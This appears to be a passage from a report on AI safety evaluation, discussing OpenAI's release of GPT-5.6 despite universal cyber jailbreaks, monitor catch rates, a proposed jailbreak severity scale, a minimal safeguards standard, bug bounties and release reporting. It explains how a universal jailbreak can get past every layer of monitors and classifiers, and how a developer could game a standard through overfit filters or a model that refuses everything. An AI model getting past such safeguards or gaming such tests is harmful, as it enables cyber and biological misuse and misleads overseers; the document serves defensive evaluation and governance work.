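OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners in late June, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI refined the safeguards during this preview and warned that they might block or delay some legitimate requests. The general release followed in July.

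OpenAI mainly argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. For cybersecurity, it considered three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It argues that criminal groups and mid-sized states lack the skills, money and equipment to carry these out, and that GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily change this. For biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their work, so frequent refusals and bans would slow them down.

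Outside tests partly support the argument about cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that the security lab Irregular found that Sol was only slightly better than GPT-5.5 and still struggled to attack well-defended targets or complete a whole attack. But Sol discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. These discoveries matter because OpenAI also wants to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets, which takes fewer steps than a bank intrusion.

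The argument is also much weaker against a universal jailbreak. On a difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber content. If an attack had ten steps that the monitor should catch, and the monitor's mistakes were independent, all ten steps would get through less than once in ten million tries. But a jailbreak that gets the first step past the monitor will probably get the others past it too, as some of AISI's jailbreaks did.

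OpenAI also relies on several layers of safeguards. For biology, it trained Sol's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests. This matters because Sol's own refusals were slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5's. Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, although it also refused far fewer harmless ones. These layers should stop many ordinary attackers, but AISI's cyber jailbreaks got past the whole system, so the layers shared weaknesses in at least that domain.

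Timm and colleagues warn developers not to count on a jailbreak making a model less capable, citing research which found that this loss of capability disappears as models improve. OpenAI's CyberGym test of Sol supports the warning.

OpenAI also argues that the release helps defenders. It found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and wants people to secure their software before models get better at attacking it. OpenAI could have given the models only to vetted defenders, for whom it already runs an access programme, but many programmers who would never apply also write software that needs fixing. Commenting on the preview in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a quick release would make the world safer if OpenAI's classifiers can tell defence from attack. AISI's results give some reason to doubt that the classifiers can do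 so reliably when someone is trying to fool them.

OpenAI promised to keep testing after the release. This is useful, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, so the plan relies on friendly testers finding them before attackers do.

The case for release depends more on what the models couldn't do than on how well the safeguards worked. Releasing a model that couldn't complete attacks on well-defended targets may have been sound, but the same argument wouldn't justify putting a much more capable model behind the same safeguards. OpenAI says that a more detailed internal report informed its decision. In its public summary, OpenAI doesn't say what result from AISI would have delayed the release, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a rule set in advance or made a judgement after seeing the results.

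### Rating how serious a finding is

A developer that is willing to release with some findings open has to decide which ones it can tolerate. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
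- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, as were the two vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

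Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical finding would be as serious as 125 low ones, so it would make no sense to average the levels or to stop when fewer than ten findings are open. A better rule would be to release only if no finding at CJS-3 or above is open and every CJS-2 finding has a date for its fix. The developer could then leave minor findings from the final test until the next planned version instead of releasing an untested fix.

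A finding's severity can change even if the system doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating can also rise, for instance when someone publishes a method that only a few testers knew. The developer should date every rating and review the open findings just before release.

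The scale would have helped in the dispute over Amazon's finding, because Anthropic and the government would both have had to score how much the method helped an attacker. They could have tested their scores by giving the same tasks to other models.

However, adding up the scores can underrate a very powerful jailbreak. One that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester has kept secret, gets no points for how easily attackers could obtain it, even though they might discover it independently. The people who choose the scores may also have an interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have an incentive to play down the severity of what outsiders report. An outside tester should score each serious finding independently of the developer, and the developer should publish both scores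 if they differ.

### What a minimum standard adds

A developer can also compare its system with what others have achieved. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers a step-by-step plan for evaluating misuse safeguards. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is narrower and simpler. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of certain common types can reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

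Failing Timm and colleagues' standard is more informative than passing it, because developers can stop the attacks it includes with publicly described defences that several companies already use. A model that fails is therefore less secure than known methods could make it, and its developer has little excuse for releasing it. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model that passes may still be easy to break with them.

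The standard is therefore useful as an early check. A developer can run it before paying expert testers, who shouldn't have to spend time on attacks that software can find. A buyer or a government can also require it without first working out how much risk is acceptable.

A developer could game the standard by training its filters on the 67 techniques. This is harder because the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI held some attacks back and will keep raising the standard. A developer could also pass by making its model refuse too much. The tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anyone who uses the standard as a condition for release should also require a test with harmless requests.

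### Testing after release

After release, many more people can attack the system, and some will report what they find. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic has opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that a system is secure, because researchers may keep quiet for reasons that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Companies' reporting channels are inconsistent, and their confidentiality agreements stop researchers from publishing. Looking for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, and companies' legal protection for people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave leads FAR.AI. But the problem is real for anyone interpreting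 a bounty, so a developer should publish how many people took part and roughly how much they tried, as well as the number of valid reports.

Automated attacks can run all the time and don't depend on anyone's willingness to report problems. OpenAI says it will run them continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use, alongside continued outside testing. Continuous attacks are particularly good at catching fixes that reopen old weaknesses. The developer should also keep adding new methods so that the attacks don't narrow to a few ideas.

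The value of this testing depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose attackers take an average of 30 days to find a new universal jailbreak after the developer blocks the last one, and the developer takes three days to notice and block it. The system would be open to attack about 9% of the time. Cutting the response to one day would reduce this to about 3%, even if jailbreaks were no harder to find. OpenAI has a rapid response team for GPT-5.6 but doesn't publish a response time. An emergency fix also creates a new version of the system, which needs a short retest within hours and a fuller one later.

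The developer should decide before release what would make it restrict or withdraw the system. For example, it could commit to limiting access to vetted users if a CJS-4 jailbreak remains unfixed for more than 24 hours. Such a commitment might have prevented part of the dispute over Fable 5.

### What the report should contain

A useful report lets readers judge the result without teaching them how to attack the system. Timm and colleagues left the details of successful jailbreaks out of their public report, and offer the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers. A developer can do the same and still publish the following:

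1. The version tested in each round, with dates and the full configuration. A product name isn't enough.
2. Who the testers were, what they could see, and how many hours, probes and dollars they used. This should include what they knew about the fixes and whether they had attacked earlier versions.
3. Where each set of attacks came from, whether the attackers could adapt to the current version, and whether the developer had used the attacks to make fixes. Readers also need the number of tries per request, the definition of success and the grader's error rates.
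4. Every fix, including those made during a round and those that failed, with its effect on harmless requests.
5. Every search that found nothing, with its length and the reason it ended.
6. The findings that are still open, with their severity, the date of each rating and the reason for not fixing them yet.
7. The stopping rule, the date when the developer chose it, and any later changes to it. If the system failed a final test before passing one, the report should give both results.
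8. Any difference between the system that the testers attacked and the one that customers receive. Besides configuration mistakes like the one that The Decoder reported for GPT-5.5, these include test accounts that the developer has exempted from bans and a filter threshold that it changed on the day of release.
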